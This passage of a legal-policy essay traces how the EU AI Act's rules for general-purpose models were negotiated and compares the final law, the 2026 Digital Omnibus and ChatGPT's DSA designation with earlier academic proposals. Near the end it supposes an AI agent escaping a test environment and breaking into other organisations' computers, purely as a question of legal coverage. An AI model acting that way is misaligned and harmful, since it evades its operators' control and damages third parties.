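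AlgorithmWatch responded on 20 November with an op-ed based on the workshop's recommendations, *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). It called the three governments' willingness to let the talks collapse reckless. It also criticised Spain's latest wording, which reserved the stricter duties for "high-impact" models with capabilities well above average. It objected that terms like "above average" were vague, that computing power and quantities of data do not measure a model's effect on society, and that a small model can do harm while a large one may be safer. The wording also delayed systemic risk monitoring until models became more powerful, and let providers avoid responsibility through their terms of use if they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse.

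The last complaint continues the essay's concern about private ordering. The objection to technical measures is also a good one. The tier for systems used at scale, which the op-ed does not mention, would have partly answered it, since the number of users gives at least some indication of a system's reach in society. AlgorithmWatch published the op-ed without naming an author and listed Müller and Spielkamp as contacts, so it is not evidence of what Helberger or Diakopoulos thought of the Spanish text.

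The compromise that the Council of the EU presidency put forward on 28 November no longer included the separate tier and attached the systemic risk duties to models alone. A model would fall under them if its training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations), or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The compromise also dropped the threshold of 45 million end users and the compulsory outside red-teaming. A company that built a very popular legal advice chatbot on somebody else's model would have had to look for systemic risks under the October outline, but not under the November one.

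The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after 36 hours of talks. They kept the tiers for models and lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the November figure. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, business and end users became factors the Commission may consider when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. The scale of use, which is central to the essay, had its own tier less than two months earlier but was now one of several considerations.

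The presidency's only stated reasons for the change were the need to merge the two positions and take account of the member states' feedback, so the change can't safely be credited to Google. Google had also opposed computing thresholds, and the final threshold was stricter than the November draft's.

The essay's influence on the text is just as hard to establish. No negotiator is known to have credited it, and Spain's notes explaining its proposals don't mention it. The resemblance to the DSA is weak evidence, because the officials involved knew that law well. Spain suggested modelling its approved red-teamers on the DSA's trusted flaggers, a mechanism that Hacker, Engel and Mauer had wanted to extend to generative AI. It also suggested running the new AI Office along the lines of a Commission centre that already helped to enforce the DSA. The computing threshold has a clearer origin, since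 a prominent research paper of July 2023 had suggested 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the November compromise.

Helberger and Diakopoulos tried once more to influence the rules after the political agreement. They and several colleagues wrote recommendations on the "technical finalisation" of the rules in *The Amsterdam Paper* (Helberger, Naudts and colleagues, 2024). This is probably the fuller version of the workshop's proposals that AlgorithmWatch had promised in September, with the two now named as authors rather than only as participants. By then little could still be changed, because the negotiators had already settled the main structure and the technical talks were due to end on 9 February 2024.

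## How the final law compares with each proposal

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is best known for postponing deadlines. The Act gives general-purpose AI its own chapter, as Helberger and Diakopoulos had wanted, but it does little about contracts. It also obliges some providers to look for systemic risks, though this duty depends mainly on how much computation was used to train a model, not on how many users it has.

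| Proposal | What the Act contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate category for general-purpose AI | Chapter V: duties for all general-purpose models, whatever their use | A general duty to correct bias; similar rules for the systems built on the models |
| Extraction fairness | Article 53: a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Permission by default, credit, payment |
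| Monitoring for systemic risks | Article 55: assessment and mitigation by providers of the most capable models | A threshold based on use; yearly independent audits |
| Scrutiny of contract terms | Articles 25 and 53: information for other companies; voluntary model terms | A check on whether terms are fair |

### A category for models

Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) covers models, whereas the essay was about systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes by adding an interface and other components to a model. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the working rule in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. The Council's 2022 definition covered plain speech-recognition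 engines, but the Act's definition probably does not.

Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must document its training, testing and evaluation for the authorities. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its limits and comply with the Act. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

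Article 53 partly achieves the aim of making providers think about bias before release, because they must describe how they looked for bias even if their terms exclude every high-risk use. Gstrein and colleagues see the Act's approach to general-purpose AI as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. But if a model ranks women lower for engineering jobs and is not classified as posing systemic risk, Article 53 does not require its provider to correct the bias.

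Ebers (2024), a professor of IT law, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that even the duty to describe bias goes too far. The industry association CCIA Europe supported the paper. Ebers argues that bias depends on context, and gives the example of Google's Gemini producing pictures of black Vikings and female popes. The example shows that a provider cannot remove bias for all uses at once, but it does not justify leaving the training data unexamined.

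### The recruiter under Article 25

Whether a system is high-risk still depends on its intended purpose. Suppose OpenAI's terms, instructions and advertising all exclude recruitment, and an employer screens CVs with ChatGPT anyway. Under Article 25, a person becomes the provider of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", if they change its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The employer therefore takes on the provider's duties, and OpenAI stops being the provider of that particular system. The Council's draft had left it unclear whether the employer would take on those duties.

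Normally, OpenAI would then have to help. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But OpenAI has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer is then responsible for a model it cannot inspect, without the help it needs, which is close to the situation the essay described.

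Another paragraph of Article 25 may help the employer. It requires the supplier of a system or model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access its customer needs, and it makes no exception for excluded uses. But an employer that clicked to accept OpenAI's standard terms is in a weak position to negotiate such an agreement.

The exclusion still achieves less than it would have under the Council's Article 4c, because the Chapter V duties on the underlying model still apply. It may also fail, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the draft, a line in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising or examples promote the excluded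 use. If OpenAI's sales material showed a recruiter sorting CVs, OpenAI would be the provider of a high-risk system and the employer only the deployer.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that the user of a general-purpose system, not its provider, defines the intended purpose. This is what happens in practice, as the essay also observed, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use the provider intends.

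The draft guidelines give providers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere. A provider that does not exclude them would have to meet the high-risk requirements for uses it cannot list. Hacker thought this nearly impossible, and Helberger and Diakopoulos feared it as over-regulation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The employer also has more time. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

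### Training data

The Act partly covers knowledge and permission, two of the four elements of extraction fairness, but not credit or payment. The public summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The summary doesn't have to list individual works, so a novelist may learn that a provider used large collections of books but not whether hers were among them.

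Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting any reservation of rights, or opt-out, under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That directive generally allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out. A novelist who doesn't want a book used for training therefore has to opt out, and doing so after training has started is unlikely to help much. Article 53 has no provisions on credit or payment.

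The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so Ebers goes too far in objecting that the copyright duty has nothing to do with safety, health or fundamental rights, which the Act is supposed to protect. The duty is still unusual for a law about dangerous uses, because the provider owes it even if nobody uses the model for anything harmful. Helberger and Diakopoulos would probably see that as an advantage.

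### Monitoring, by computing power

Article 55 of the Act comes closest to the essay's proposal on monitoring. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and assess and reduce risks from developing, selling or using them. Because this last duty covers risks from use, it continues after release, as the essay proposed.

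The DSA decides who has to do this by number of users, whereas Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, puts the number of models above that threshold at around twenty-five.

Before it releases a model, a provider knows how much computation it used, which makes the test easier to apply than a count of future users. But computing power does not measure a model's effect on society, as AlgorithmWatch objected during the negotiations.

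Scale of use still matters when the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold. It can designate one whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure; Carey's one million was not adopted. A very popular model below the threshold could therefore come under Article 55, but only if the Commission designates it.

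The two laws also differ in the harms they cover. Article 34 of the DSA covers a service's effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public health, among other things. The AI Act has a similar list, but Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Cornelia Kutterer, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, compared this definition with the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as false statements, bias, disinformation and overreliance. Researchers had already found most of these risks in smaller models. On a literal reading, the bad legal advice that harmed the tenant might not count as a systemic risk, because weaker chatbots also give bad legal advice.

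Both laws leave the first assessment to the company and give the Commission the power to supervise it. The DSA also requires yearly independent audits and gives outside researchers access to data. Chapter V does neither, and Kutterer noted that it has no access rules for researchers who want to test closed models. The definition also keeps the words "reasonably foreseeable", the limit that Helberger and Diakopoulos criticised in 2024.

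### The dispute over systemic risk

Kutterer, Ebers and Carey all find the category unclear. Kutterer considers the definitions circular, because systemic risks are defined as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. She also expects the threshold to become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get better performance from less computation.

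Ebers goes further and considers the category inconsistent with the rest of the Act. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and nobody can calculate that for "society as a whole". In his view, providers of general-purpose models cannot foresee concrete risks, and regulating these models means regulating a technology instead of its dangerous uses. He adds that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold. That may be true, but such lobbying would be expected to loosen the threshold, and the negotiators' final figure was ten times stricter than the one in the November 2023 compromise.

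Carey argues that the Act makes uncertainty permanent instead of reducing it. He compares its computing threshold to EU fisheries law, which regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that smaller fish could escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the larger fish was right. The threshold likewise writes the knowledge of one moment into law. Carey says the threshold wrongly treats smaller models as free of systemic risk, but he overlooks the Commission's power to designate them as posing such a risk.

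Kutterer disagrees with Ebers's conclusion. She thinks a risk category that applies across uses broadens the risk-based approach without abandoning it, and that the rules can adapt as the technology changes. Her point about adaptability is convincing for the threshold, which the Commission can amend without a new law and was reviewing in 2026. It is less convincing for the definition of systemic risk, which is in Article 3 and can be changed only by Parliament and the Council.

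Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which Article 56 provides for. A provider may follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Providers, academics and civil society groups helped draft it. Carey objects that the companies that create the risks therefore help define them, and will tend to favour risks they can measure. The third draft gave some support to this worry by moving risks to fundamental rights to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration", separate from the risks that every signatory had to assess.

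In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that this made assessing such risks voluntary. The final Code, from July 2025, partly meets the objection. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, which has to consider fundamental rights and society as a whole. A provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, so a biased hiring model might get far less attention than one that could help build a weapon.

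### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act moved away from counting users, but the DSA still has a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million. It was not obvious that a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the classification depends on the service's function.

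On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the same DSA articles that Helberger and Diakopoulos had proposed as a model. Their essay did not suggest that a chatbot might itself qualify under the DSA.

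However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties under this designation apply to ChatGPT's search function. If the tenant asks about an eviction notice and ChatGPT answers without searching the web, it is unclear whether the DSA applies.

The two laws also overlap. Under a recital of the AI Act, a passage that explains the legal text, a model built into a designated platform or search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if the company manages its risks under the DSA. This presumption no longer holds if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Kutterer pointed out that the company running the service may not have developed the model, so its risk assessment could leave out how the developer trained it. This matters less for ChatGPT because OpenAI both develops the model and runs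 the service.

### Contracts and end users

The final law adopts the least from the essay's third proposal. Companies that build on a model now have a right to information about it, which helps with the unequal knowledge that Helberger and Diakopoulos described. The AI Office may also write voluntary standard terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Article 25 omits Parliament's proposed ban on unfair terms imposed on small companies.

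The draft guidelines do require regulators to examine terms of service, though for a different reason. An authority deciding whether a system is high-risk has to check whether the system's terms, manuals and advertising agree with each other. A contract could pass that test and still put all the liability on the customer.

The final law gives people affected by AI systems more protection than the draft did. From December 2027, Article 26 requires an employer to tell applicants if it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets applicants ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. However, the employer may not know why the model ranked them as it did, and the article gives applicants no right to ask OpenAI. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, and Article 89 lets companies that build on a model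 complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

The tenant gains much less. Private legal advice is not on the high-risk list, so the tenant has no right to an explanation. The tenant may complain, but a wrong answer is not in itself a breach of the Act. Carey calls this kind of case a blind spot because the Act recognises systemic risk in models, but most of the systems through which people use those models are subject only to transparency duties. The Omnibus has extended the AI Office's supervision to some systems whose provider also makes the model, and to AI in very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT therefore has a more powerful supervisor, but the Omnibus adds no duty to give sound legal advice.

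### Enforcement and AI agents

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

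It is less clear whether these powers would apply if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped a company's test environment and broke into other organisations' computers. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could hardly claim this exclusion for an agent running on a model already on sale. It would have a stronger case if the model were unreleased. But Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet is being tested in those conditions. The company could reply that it never meant to test the agent there.

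Agents also make intended purpose harder to apply. If a manager tells one to "find us an engineer", it may collect and rank CVs without being told to. The manager has not explicitly chosen a high-risk use, and the provider may have advertised only a general assistant. Under the draft guidelines, the provider could still be responsible, because ranking applicants is a foreseeable use that it did not exclude. If it did exclude recruitment, the question is whether the manager changed the system's purpose merely by giving the instruction. The think tank CERRE warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that systems can move between risk tiers in this way when someone uses them in a new context.

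The European Commission says that agents don't need a separate category, because the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designating it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. It is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will have to set out when a change of use makes a deployer a provider.
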